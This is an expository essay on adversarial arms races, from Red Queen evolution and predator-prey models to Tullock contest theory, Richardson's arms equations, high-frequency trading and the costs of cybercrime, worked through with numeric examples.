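# Adversarial arms races: what they cost, and why a sudden leap by one side can do great damage

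## What an adversarial arms race is

An adversarial arms race is a contest in which each side's improvement makes the other less successful and so prompts it to improve. Such contests occur between predators and prey, between parasites and hosts, and between armed states. Computer security is largely an arms race between people who break into systems and people who try to keep them out. According to an HSTalks lecture, the Oxford English Dictionary dates the phrase "arms race" to 1936, when it referred to the arms build-up before the Second World War.

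The usual image for such a contest comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*. Alice and the Red Queen run until Alice is out of breath, then stop under the tree where they started. The Queen explains that in her country "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place" (Project Gutenberg text), and that anyone who wants to get somewhere else must run at least twice as fast. People quote the second part less often, but it matters just as much, because a side that runs twice as fast leaves the other behind.

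### From fossils to foxes

Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, borrowed the Queen in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. He took groups such as trilobites and mammals, counted how many of their members had survived to each age, and plotted the logarithm of that count against age. Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), a blog post that goes through the paper, reports that these plots fill six and a half of its pages and that most of the lines are roughly straight. A straight line on such a plot means a constant rate of loss. If a group starts with N₀ members and they die out at a rate δ per million years, then after t million years

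N(t) = N₀ e^(−δt)

members remain, and δ does not depend on t. The rate differs between groups (early trilobites died out about twice as fast as late ones), but within a group the old are as likely to vanish as the young. A long history gives a genus no protection, as Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* explains the result.

This is odd, because natural selection keeps weeding out the less fit, so the lineages that remain ought to get safer with time. Van Valen argued that the species around them improve too. One species' gain is a loss to its neighbours, and the gains and losses roughly cancel, so every species' surroundings get worse at a steady average rate even when the climate and landscape stay the same. In his account, species can keep improving without becoming any safer from extinction.

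Van Valen's law has held up less well than the Red Queen metaphor. At the end of the 1970s, Van Valen still maintained in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* that the law fitted all or almost all the ecologically uniform groups for which he had data. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) calls it controversial and notes doubts about the fossil evidence. Nautilus reports that University of Zurich researchers working from 20,000 fossils found that it fails for sharks and rays. An arms race does not require straight survivorship curves, only the mechanism Van Valen proposed to explain them, but that mechanism has critics too. In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) built a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes. Calling a rivalry a Red Queen race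 therefore requires evidence that it is one.

Van Valen was thinking about whole communities of species. In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, narrowed the idea to lineages that act on each other directly. An adaptation in the predator changes what natural selection favours in the prey, and the prey's counter-adaptation changes what selection favours in the predator. If this continues, the result may be a runaway escalation. Dawkins and Krebs called a race symmetric when both sides are trying to do the same thing and asymmetric when one attacks and the other defends, as with cuckoos and the birds whose nests they exploit.

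Dawkins and Krebs also asked what might put one side ahead. Their best-known answer is the life-dinner principle, which says that the rabbit runs faster than the fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Wiktionary's *life-dinner principle* says they took the image from Aesop. A fox that loses a chase may still breed, but a rabbit that loses one never breeds again. Selection for winning the chase should therefore be stronger on the rabbit, and defence should tend to stay ahead of attack.

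It took until 2024 for anyone to put much of this into equations, and the principle came out weaker than its reputation. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, modelled a population of predators and a population of prey and asked how much longer an individual on each side would live if the share of attacks that end in a kill, p, moved slightly in its favour. In their model selection presses harder on the prey only when

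b < (ap)² × (N_y / N_x) × (μ_y / μ_x)

Here b is how readily a predator starves when it hunts badly, a is the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, N_y and N_x are the numbers of predators and prey, and μ_y and μ_x are their death rates from all other causes. With one attack per unit of time, a 50% chance of success and equal death rates from other causes, the life-dinner principle holds for any b below 0.25 if there are as many predators as prey, but only for b below 0.0025 if there are a hundred prey to each predator. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, and a rabbit that seldom meets a fox has little to gain from being faster. Dawkins had named this the rare-enemy principle, but he and Krebs had never compared the two principles in a model. McLean and colleagues conclude that the life-dinner principle is true "all else being equal", which is seldom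 the case.

Dawkins and Krebs thought a lopsided arms race could end by driving a species extinct, as the blog Evilutionary Biologist (2008) recounts. Brockhurst and colleagues, who cite them on this point, add that escalation can instead stop at a stable equilibrium. If extreme weapons and defences burden their owners enough, escalation may also give way to a period in which both sides disarm, and then start again. There is little evidence of disarmament in nature, but some populations of poisonous newts and the garter snakes that eat them have levels of toxin and resistance so badly matched that they may be in such a phase.

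### Attack, defence and two ways of measuring them

The attacker is the side that gains by getting through the other's defenses, and the defender is the side that loses when that happens. One party can be both, as each nuclear power is. Either side can start a new round, as Frozen Evolution's *XVIII.4 Coevolution often resembles an arms race* points out.

A side's absolute capability is what it can do against a fixed task, and its relative capability is what it can do against its current opponent. A second model by McLean and colleagues illustrates the difference. Predators and prey each have a running speed, the faster animal wins the encounter, and both populations evolve. Speed is absolute capability, and p, the predators' success rate, measures relative capability, with 0.5 meaning that neither side is ahead. Over much of the model's range, both populations keep getting faster at the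 same pace while p settles at a constant value. This is a Red Queen race in the strict sense, in which both sides improve in absolute terms while their relative position stays about the same.

When predators are rare enough in the model, p can also climb close to 1, so that nearly every attack kills, but it never settles close to 0. Prey that hardly ever meet a predator are under little pressure to improve, even if every meeting is fatal, whereas failing predators are under heavy pressure. The model leaves out the trade-offs of being fast, which might change this result. It still shows that a defender can be far behind and have no strong incentive to catch up.

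In an arms race, just keeping the same position relative to competitors takes a lot of resources. Heylighen (1993), in *The Red Queen Principle*, gives the example of trees in a forest, each of which grows taller to get out of its neighbours' shade. They all end up tall and get about as much light as before, but each now has a trunk to maintain.

The offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. If the defender must spend three pounds to cancel each pound the attacker spends, the balance favours the attacker. Relative capability also depends on budgets, so a rich defender can hold off an attacker for years even when the balance is against it. Scholars dispute whether the balance ever moves much.

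### What it gets confused with

According to the HSTalks lecture, each side in an arms race continually aims to be better than the other or to deflect whatever the other does. There is no absolute goal, so neither side can end the race by crossing a finish line. Unlike a runner's time over a hundred metres, a lock's strength means very little unless we know what burglars can do.

Rivals in ordinary competition also make each other worse off, and Van Valen grouped it with predation and parasitism. Later theorists separate it from the other two. Brockhurst and colleagues explain that competing species tend to evolve apart, towards different foods or places, and the pressure between them weakens as they do. Firms do much the same when they look for a niche. An attacker can't move away from the defender like this because it lives off the defender, and even a parasite that switches to a new host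 still needs a host.

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when one state arms because it feels unsafe, and its neighbour arms too because it cannot tell whether those arms are for defence or attack. Both end up less safe, though neither wanted a fight. Some arms races start this way, but many don't, and the difference matters for anyone who wants to stop one. Reassurance and inspections can in principle resolve a security dilemma, but they don't help when one side really does intend harm, as a fox does to a rabbit.

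Cycles are the hardest to tell from an arms race, partly because biologists call both of them Red Queen dynamics. In a cycle, parasites specialise in the most common type of host, so a rare type escapes them and spreads until it becomes the common type and the parasites switch to it. Old strategies come back and neither side gets stronger. One way to tell the two apart is to test one side against past versions of its opponent. Today's defender should easily beat last year's attacker in an escalating race, but it may not in a cycle, because it may have given up the defence that used to work.

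The same two enemies can engage in both kinds of contest. Brockhurst and colleagues describe laboratory experiments with a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, and a virus that infects it. At first the bacteria grew more resistant and the virus more infectious. After a long escalation, different types replaced one another without either side getting any stronger, apparently because the accumulated cost of resistance had left the bacteria less able to respond. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance costs more, there was no escalation, which suggests that the cost of resistance determines which kind of contest occurs.

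They also describe a chase, in which victims can evolve in many different directions and their enemies keep adapting to each change. A chase still counts as an arms race, because each side's change lowers the other's success and prompts a response, but no single scale measures which side is stronger. Much of computer security probably resembles a chase more than it resembles trees growing taller.

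### Three hard cases

The contest between malware and antivirus software passes the test. A vendor learns to recognise a malicious program, and its author disguises it. The vendor then starts looking at what programs do as well as what they look like, and the author disguises the program's behaviour too. Vendors also compete with each other for customers, but that is ordinary competition alongside the race. Whether the race escalates or cycles depends partly on whether the vendor keeps its old signatures, the patterns by which a scanner recognises known programs. Old malware stays useless if the vendor keeps every signature, but it can come back if the vendor drops some to save space.

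Two firms hurrying to launch the same product are not in an adversarial arms race, though they fit a loose reading of the definition. When one firm speeds up, the other becomes less likely to be first, so it speeds up too. But neither firm's work is to defeat the other's, and a product that works keeps working whatever the rival does. Their race also ends at launch. If one firm starts stealing the other's designs or sabotaging its servers, an arms race begins between the attackers and the people guarding the servers, and it will outlast the launch. The waste can look similar in both kinds of race, and economists' models of contests cover both.

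Suppose a state doubles its missile force because it wrongly believes its neighbour is doing the same. Only one side is arming, so there is no arms race yet. One begins if the neighbour becomes alarmed and arms in response, which is an example of the security dilemma.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, draws a related distinction about companies and countries hurrying to build AI. She argues that the fact that they are racing does not show that their incentives reward racing. She compares them to cities that haul wooden horses through their own gates for fear that an enemy city will get its horse in first, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Her example differs from the imaginary rival because all the cities really are racing. In both cases, though, the test is whether a side that stopped would lose anything. If it would not, its claim that it has no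 choice is false, even if every other side is racing.

### The argument in five premises

The case that arms races are dangerous as well as expensive rests on five claims.

1. Each side must keep spending to hold its position, because the other side's improvements wear away the value of what it already has.
2. The pressure hardens systems. Defenders remove weaknesses and add protection in response to attacks that they have met or expect.
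3. The hardening fits attacks that defenders have already seen, and paying for it uses up slack: money, staff, time or spare capacity that nobody has committed to the present contest.
4. Attack capability sometimes leaps, meaning that attackers gain more than defenders can match within their normal response time.
5. Damage accumulates until the defences catch up, and some of it is permanent.

If all five hold, a long stalemate is poor evidence of safety. A defender who has repelled every attack for ten years has shown only that it can withstand the attacks made so far. When an attacker leaps ahead, the loss depends on how fast damage builds up and how long the defender takes to respond. The defender takes longer because it has used its spare resources to maintain the stalemate, so the race itself causes part of the harm. It would follow that defenders should sometimes accept slightly worse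 results against current attacks to keep resources in reserve.

The argument depends on some of these claims more than others. Without leaps, the race is like Heylighen's forest, wasteful but stable. If a side could stop devoting resources to the race without losing anything, then its use of resources and any resulting shortage of slack are choices. If the pressure doesn't harden anything, a leap still does damage, perhaps more, but the cause is weakness that has little to do with the race.

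The third claim has two parts: hardening works only against attacks already seen, and the defender has no people or money to spare. Either part can be false on its own. Hardening might carry over to attacks that nobody has seen, and a leap would then have to be much larger to get through. Or hardening might be narrow while the defender still has people and money to spare, in which case a leap gets through and the defender recovers quickly. The argument is strongest where both parts hold. If defenders can reverse all the damage afterwards, a leap means a bad month and a large bill, and the case for keeping people and money in reserve depends on whether that costs less than recovering.

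A defender can also make a sudden leap, leaving attackers with tools suited to defenses that no longer exist. The harm is usually smaller, since an attacker who fails mostly loses what it hoped to gain. This is the life-dinner principle again, applied to a single encounter, and McLean and colleagues do not dispute it in that form.

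## Why both sides keep paying, and how much

The argument's first premise is that neither side in an arms race can stop spending without losing ground. Most economists who test this sort of claim start from a model that Gordon Tullock, an American economist, published in 1980. In the model, two people bid for a political favour, and both pay their bids even though only one gets the favour. Economists call such a prize a rent, a gain that comes from holding a right rather than from producing something. Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies the same model to lawsuits, election advertising and wars. It also fits attackers and defenders, as long as both are spending on something that only one of them can have.

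### Two equal rivals

Suppose the prize is worth V to each side. One side spends x and the other spends y, and the side that spends x wins with probability

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how strongly spending affects the outcome. At r = 0, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever it spends. At r = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, as if each pound bought a lottery ticket. At higher values, a small lead in spending gives a large lead in the odds.

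After paying its costs, the side that spends x can expect

V x^r / (x^r + y^r) − x

It does best to raise its spending until the last pound brings back exactly one pound, which happens when

r V x^(r−1) y^r / (x^r + y^r)² = 1

Because the rivals are equal, we can look for a solution in which y = x. The left side then shrinks to rV/(4x), so each side spends

x = rV/4

and together they spend rV/2. With a prize of 100 and r = 1, each side spends 25 and the total is 50. With r = 2, each spends 50 and the total is 100, so on average nobody gains anything. Rent dissipation is the share of the prize that the contestants together spend on trying to win it, and here it goes from half to all.

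Neither side can do better by changing its spending alone. When r = 1, a side that cuts its spending from 25 to 15 saves 10, but its chance of winning drops from 50% to 37.5%, so its expected gain after costs falls from 25 to 22.5. If it raises its spending to 35 instead, it wins 58% of the time, but its expected gain falls to 23.3. If it stops spending altogether, it is certain to lose.

Both sides would be better off with a truce. If each spent only 5, the odds would still be even and each would have an expected gain of 45. But a side that knows its rival is spending 5 does best by spending about 17. That gives it a 78% chance of winning and an expected gain of about 60, while the expected gain of the side that kept its word falls to about 17. So a truce needs a way to check what each side spends and to punish cheating.

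The formula stops working above r = 2. At r = 3 it would have each side spend 75 for an even chance at 100, so each would do better not to compete. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that the two sides instead vary their bids at random, and that their expected total never exceeds the prize. Tullock and others had concluded from the formula that rivals might together spend more than the prize was worth. That can still happen in a particular round. When there are two bidders and the higher bid always wins, it happens half the time, according to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*.

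### Cheaper tools, same bill

Corchón's version of the model includes a cost c for each unit of effort, where effort might mean patrols, attempted break-ins or lines of code checked. Two equal rivals each put in rV/(4c) units. If c falls from 1 to 0.5 for both, each doubles its effort from 25 units to 50 but still spends 25, and the odds stay even. This Red Queen race is a reason to doubt that cheaper security tools will bring security budgets down, since attackers get cheaper tools too.

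Now suppose that a new tool halves the unit cost and each side can choose whether to adopt it. With a prize of 100 and r = 1, Corchón's formulas for rivals with different costs give these results:

| | Neither has the tool | Only A has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's spending | 25 | 22.2 | 25 |
| B's spending | 25 | 22.2 | 25 |
| A's chance of winning | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| A's expected gain after spending | 25 | 44.4 | 25 |
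| B's expected gain after spending | 25 | 11.1 | 25 |

If the tool costs 5 to develop, each side should develop it whatever the other does. With the tool, A expects 39.4 instead of 25 if B doesn't develop it, and 20 instead of 11.1 if B does. So both develop it, and each ends up with 20 instead of 25.

The model covers a single round. To conclude that both sides must keep paying, we must also assume that what a side bought last year is worth little this year. Whether that holds depends on what it bought. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, distinguishes detection from prevention. A defender has to improve its detection each time the attacker improves, but if it removes a dangerous function altogether, the attacker can't exploit that function however much they improve. The paper's numbers are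 only illustrative, but the distinction seems right. A defender doesn't have to keep paying to protect a service it has switched off, so the assumption applies to whatever it wants to keep running.

### Unequal rivals and real people

Attackers and defenders seldom have the same amount at stake. Suppose a customer database is worth 100 to the company that holds it and 50 to a thief, with r = 1 and equal unit costs. The company spends x and the thief spends y, and their two conditions are

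100y / (x + y)² = 1 and 50x / (x + y)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives x = 2y. Putting that back gives y = 11.1 and x = 22.2, so the company keeps its database two times in three. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) derives a general formula for any number of contestants with different prizes and costs, and it gives the same spending.

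Total spending is now 33.3, down from 50 when both sides valued the prize at 100. The thief has less to gain, so he spends less, and the company can then spend less too. After costs, the company expects 44.4, less than the 50 it would expect from a free coin toss. Corchón calculates that the side with more at stake prefers the contest to a coin toss only if it values the prize at least 2.4 times as much as its rival does.

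In this two-sided contest the thief never gives up entirely, however small his prize. Díaz-García and colleagues show that when there are three or more contestants, any whose costs are too high for the prize they expect will stay out. Adding contestants raises total spending, at least when they are all alike, although each one spends less. By Corchón's formula, two equal rivals at r = 1 together spend 50% of the prize, five spend 80% and ten spend 90%.

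People in laboratory experiments tend to spend more than these formulas predict. In an early experiment by Millner and Pratt, which Baye and colleagues discuss, pairs competed for a prize of $8. The predicted spending at r = 1 was $2 each, but the average was $2.24. Later experiments found much larger gaps. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, found a median excess of 72% across the experiments he reviewed. At that rate, our two equal rivals would spend 43 each, or 86 of the 100 between them. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, revisit earlier analyses of 30 experiments, which found that the excess grows with the number of contestants.

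Outside the laboratory, by contrast, companies often spend very little on lobbying compared with what the favours are worth, which economists call the Tullock paradox. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022), in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests*, offer a way to reconcile this with the laboratory results. If each extra pound of prize matters less to people than the one before, they will spend more in proportion to small prizes, such as those in experiments, than to large ones. Whether or not that explanation is right, rV/4 is only a benchmark, and the cost of a particular arms race has to be measured.

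### Rivals who only react

Tullock's rivals calculate. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, studied rivals who merely react to each other. He said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". If x and y are the two countries' yearly spending on arms, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

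The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The restraint terms a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds each country back. The constants g and h stand for grievances and ambitions that would make a country arm even if its neighbour had no weapons.

If g and h are positive, spending settles at a steady level when ab > kl and grows without limit when ab < kl. Suppose one country permanently spends one unit more. Its neighbour eventually raises its own spending by l/b units, and the first country responds with a further (k/a) × (l/b) units. The responses shrink with each round and die out if this product is less than one, and grow with each round if it is more than one.

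Suppose k = l = 1, a = b = 2 and g = h = 10, and both countries start with no spending. The race settles because ab = 4 is greater than kl = 1. Each country spends 6.3 after one year and 9.5 after three, and levels off at 10. If they had ignored each other (k = l = 0), each would have levelled off at 5, so the rivalry doubles each country's long-run spending.

With the terms swapped, so that k = l = 2 and a = b = 1, each country spends 17 after one year, 64 after two and 191 after three, and the equations put no limit on this growth.

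Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War. He added up the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary for each year from 1909 to 1913, then plotted each year's increase against the total. The points fell very close to a straight line, as his equations predict for a runaway race. But many theories can fit these data, because five years of budgets give only four increases.

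The equations also have no budget limit. A real runaway race has to end, perhaps in war or bankruptcy, or because one government changes its mind, which changes k. Rivals who calculate also behave differently from the equations when spending is high. Corchón notes that a contestant's best reply in Tullock's model first rises and then falls as its rival spends more. With a prize of 100 and r = 1, it falls once the rival spends more than 25, because the prize no longer justifies the extra spending.

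### Defences that make attack more worthwhile

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, applies Tullock's contest to AI in computer security and adds something it lacks, which is that attackers study the defences in front of them and pay to defeat them. In his model the probability of a break-in is

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)]

Here a and d are the amounts of AI that the attacker and the defender deploy, q₀ is the probability of a break-in before either deploys any, and s is the breadth of the signals that the defender's systems can draw on. The attacker's AI strengthens attacks on any target, so h rises with a. It also makes the defender's AI less effective, so δ falls with a. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. If the defender has deployed no AI, only the first effect remains.

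As a made-up example, let q₀ = 50%, s = 1, h(a) = √(1 + a) and δ(a) = 1/(1 + a), and suppose the attacker goes from no AI to a = 3. Its chance of success rises from 50% to 67% against a target with no AI defences, and from 17% to 50% against a target with d = 4. The defended target is still safer, but the attacker gains 33 percentage points against it instead of 17, so the defender's investment gives the attacker more reason to buy AI.

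This eventually stops. With d = 100, the same AI raises the attacker's chance only from 1% to 7%. Bono finds this pattern when the discount is moderate, with the attacker investing first more and then less as defences grow.

Bono also proves that if the model has a single resting point, both sides move towards it from wherever they start. Unlike Richardson's countries, they cannot keep raising their spending without limit, because neither will spend more than it stands to gain or lose. When attackers find it hard to erode defences, they soon give up on AI and the race settles at low spending. When erosion is easy, both sides settle at heavy investment. A defender who invests late reaches the same resting point as one who invests early, but suffers more break-ins on the way.

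The proof excludes cases where defences weaken very quickly as attackers invest, which can have several resting points. Bono also holds the attacker's technology fixed, which makes sense for studying a stalemate but leaves out sudden leaps.

His main result is about sharing information. A company has many places to defend, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts, and its analysts have only so much attention to spread over them. Bono compares the two sides with a ratio R, which is how much a little more attacking AI raises the risk of a break-in divided by how much a little more defensive AI lowers it. Before either side has invested,

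R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

N is the number of places to defend, α is the strength of the attacker's AI and δ₀ is the effectiveness of the defender's. The exponent ρ measures how much the defender's attention thins out as N grows, and γ measures how much a warning in one place helps detection in the others. Suppose there are ten places, α = 0.5, δ₀s = 1 and attention thins out fully (ρ = 1). If the places share no warnings (γ = 0), R₀ is 5, which heavily favours the attacker. Full sharing (γ = 1) reduces it to 0.5, and half-sharing (γ = 0.5) reduces it to 0.91, which just favours the defender.

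That result applies to places within one organisation. Bono argues that it also applies to sharing between organisations. A campaign against two hundred companies may look like noise to each of them and become obvious only when they pool what they have seen. But a company that contributes its data bears the full burden of doing so and gets only a small part of the benefit, so companies will probably share too little.

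Bono also argues that companies buy too much private defence, since some of what a company gains by protecting itself comes from sending attackers to its neighbours. He says he has not derived these two claims from a model with many defenders. He also cites work by Gordon and colleagues (2015) that supports the opposite conclusion about private defence. When break-ins spread from company to company, each company's defences protect the others, and companies buy too little. Which effect is larger probably depends on the kind of attack.

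Sharing may also change what attackers try. A complicated attack leaves traces in several places, and a defender who can connect them may push the attacker back to simpler methods. Bono shows that this happens once the defender's ability to connect traces passes a threshold. However, he assumes that complex attacks are worthwhile when the defender connects nothing and not worthwhile when the defender connects everything, and these assumptions nearly guarantee the result. He adds that a state with a valuable target would switch methods and keep attacking.

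### Racing for microseconds

Stock markets provide some of the best measurements of an arms race, because exchanges timestamp every order. A trading firm posts prices at which it will buy and sell. When news makes those prices out of date, the firm rushes to cancel them while other firms rush to trade at the old prices first, which traders call sniping. The firm with the stale prices is the defender and the snipers are the attackers, although the same firms do both. Exchanges handle orders one at a time in order of arrival, so r in Tullock's model is very large, and a firm that is a millionth of a second ahead wins outright.

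Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Using data from 2005 to 2011, they looked for moments when one price had moved and the other had not yet caught up. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from it hardly changed. Competition had raised the speed a firm needed to win that profit without eliminating it.

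Budish and colleagues put the prize for this one pair of investments at about $75 million a year. To compete for prizes like it, Spread Networks spent a reported $300 million laying a cable between New York and Chicago. The cable cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

The data in that study showed opportunities but not the firms that tried for them and failed. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) used the London Stock Exchange's record of every message it received, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, for FTSE 350 shares over about nine weeks in 2015. Races for a FTSE 100 share occurred about once a minute and most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of all trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80%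 of the wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half of the smallest step by which a price can move, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across stock markets worldwide, and that ending them would cut the market's cost of trading by 17%. Ordinary investors pay for the races, because firms that expect snipers to catch them post worse prices to protect themselves.

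The $5 billion is the size of the prize, but outsiders can't see how much firms spend on speed. If anyone could enter the race, contest theory would predict spending close to the full amount. Six firms win most of the races, though, so some of the prize is probably profit.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges stop trading continuously and instead collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the orders were matched, which is one-thousandth of the interval. If news arrived earlier, everyone would have time to react, and firms would have to compete on price. In the Tullock model this amounts to lowering r, which reduces spending by both sides.

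Few exchanges have adopted frequent auctions. Many earn money by selling fast connections, and Taiwan's stock exchange, which had used frequent auctions for years, switched to continuous trading in 2020. An exchange at least has someone in charge who could change the rules, but nobody can impose rules on burglars.

### The cost of cybercrime

In computer security the costs are harder to find, and many published estimates come from companies that sell protection. Ross Anderson and seven co-authors tried to produce better estimates in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012). They separated criminals' earnings, victims' losses, indirect costs such as customers avoiding online banking, and the cost of defence, and collected the best figures they could find for each type of crime. Some of their worldwide totals are rough because they are British figures scaled up by Britain's share of the world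 economy.

For crimes that exist only because of computers, they found that defence and indirect costs were at least ten times what the criminals took. For example, one network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded a billion dollars.

Anderson and a partly different group of co-authors repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Smartphones and cloud computing had changed how people used computers, but the pattern of costs was much the same. Tax and welfare fraud, which now count as computer crime because people file the forms online, cost a typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Payment fraud cost tens of dollars, and purely computer-based crimes cost tens of cents. Defence against payment fraud and computer-based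 crime cost tens of dollars. Both papers recommend spending less on protection such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals, because a small number of gangs commit many of the offences.

Reported losses have risen a great deal since then. In its April 2025 report, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, a third more than the year before. The largest category, at about $6.6 billion, was investment fraud, in which criminals mostly deceive people and don't need to break into anything. Gartner, a market research firm, put worldwide spending on information security in 2024 at $193 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the FBI counts only losses reported to it, mostly in the United States, while Gartner covers the whole world, but they give no sign that defence has become cheap.

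Defence can also damage what it protects, and this damage never appears in a security budget. *Challenges in cybersecurity* (Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, 2021) compares security so strict that a computer cannot run legitimate programs to an autoimmune disorder, in which the body attacks itself.

### What resistance costs a fruit fly

Biologists can measure what animals give up for a defence by breeding animals that have more of it. Alex Kraaijeveld and Charles Godfray (1997) did this with fruit flies and a wasp that lays its eggs inside fly larvae. If the larva's blood cells surround the egg and kill it, the fly survives. Otherwise the young wasp eats the larva from inside. The researchers exposed each generation of larvae to wasps and bred from the survivors. Within five generations, the share of larvae that survived an attack rose from about one in twenty to more than half.

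They then raised resistant and ordinary larvae alongside competing flies, with no wasps present. The resistant larvae did as well as the ordinary ones when food was plentiful, but fewer resistant larvae than ordinary ones survived when food was short. This may explain why resistance was so rare in the flies they started with, since it makes larvae less likely to survive food shortages and doesn't benefit flies that never meet a wasp.

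The wasps did not evolve during the experiment, so it measures only what one side gives up to improve, not what both sides give up over a whole race. Even that loss is easy to miss. Someone who had tested the flies only with plenty of food would have concluded that resistance had no drawback. A company may likewise not notice how much of its spare capacity its defences have used up until it needs the same people for something else.

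### Is it all waste?

This spending is not necessarily wasted, because it also prevents harm. A lock on a house that nobody burgles is useful if it kept burglars away. Filters are a large part of the reason spammers earn so little, so comparing the billion dollars with the $2.7 million does not show that the world spends too much on filters. That would require knowing how much more harm spam would do if people spent a little less, which Anderson and his co-authors did not measure. Their case for spending more on the police is stronger, because arresting one gang can spare millions of people the trouble of defending against it.

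In Tullock's model, the same spending can be both deterrence and waste. Each of the equal rivals has to spend its 25, because otherwise the other side would take the prize. Yet if both cut their spending to 5, the odds would not change, so the two together gain nothing from the extra spending. The first premise depends only on each side needing to spend. Two governments can sometimes reduce the waste by agreeing to cut together. A company can't make that agreement with criminals, and deterrence is worth whatever losses it prevents for the company.

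Arms races can also produce useful things by accident. British codebreakers built Colossus, one of the first electronic computers, to read German messages. Corchón allows for this in his model by letting the prize grow with the contestants' total effort. He distinguishes contests a government should stop, such as a fight over a monopoly, from those it might subsidise, such as a race to make a discovery. Most real arms races probably fall between the two. But by-products count in a race's favour only if they are worth more than what the same people would otherwise have made. Engineers who cut a millisecond from the link between Chicago and New York learn things that are useful elsewhere, but they would also have learnt useful things in other jobs.

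## How pressure from attackers makes systems stronger

The second premise is that attackers harden the systems they attack, because defenders repair what attackers break. The repairs don't always add up, though. A company can fix flaws every week for ten years and still have as many as when it started. Whether it makes progress depends on three conditions:

1. Defenders remove weaknesses faster than they add new ones.
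2. Fixes last, so later changes don't bring old weaknesses back.
3. Each fix stops a class of attacks, not just the attack that prompted it.

A defender with only a few weaknesses could fix them one at a time, without needing fixes that cover whole classes. When there are many thousands, such fixes can make the difference between months of work and decades.

### Pools that empty and pools that refill

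Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each year its developers find and fix a fifth of those that remain. Meanwhile, new features add a flaws a year. If the program has F flaws this year, next year it has

0.8F + a

| New flaws per year | Flaws after 5 years | Flaws after 10 years | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328 | 107 | 0 |
| 100 | 664 | 554 | 500 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
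| 300 | 1,336 | 1,446 | 1,500 |

With 200 new flaws a year, the developers fix 200 flaws every year and the program never gets any safer. They fix the same number in the first year in all four cases, so we can't judge much from the number of fixes about whether a system is getting harder to attack. The trend is more useful, because the same effort finds fewer flaws each year if fewer remain. When nobody adds new flaws, the developers find 200 in the first year, 160 in the second and 128 in the third.

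Systems get stronger more slowly when fixes are lost. If a quarter of the fixes are undone, perhaps because someone copies old code back in, the developers remove only 15% of the flaws a year instead of 20%. With 100 new flaws a year, the number of flaws then levels off at about 667 instead of 500.

Doubling the share of flaws that developers find each year has the same long-run effect as halving the number they add. But attackers can often use the same tools to find flaws, whereas adding fewer flaws helps only the defender.

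### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled a contest in which attackers and defenders search the same program for flaws. The program has N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, in which case it is called a zero day. The attacker can expect to end up with

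min(N, A) × [N − min(N, D)] / N

zero days, which is the number of flaws it finds times the share that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, the results are as follows.

| Defender's effort | Zero days if the attacker matches it | Zero days if the attacker doubles it | Attacker's effort per zero day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 25 | 19 | 38 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 2 |
| 75 | 19 | 25 | 4 |
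| 90 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | no amount is enough |

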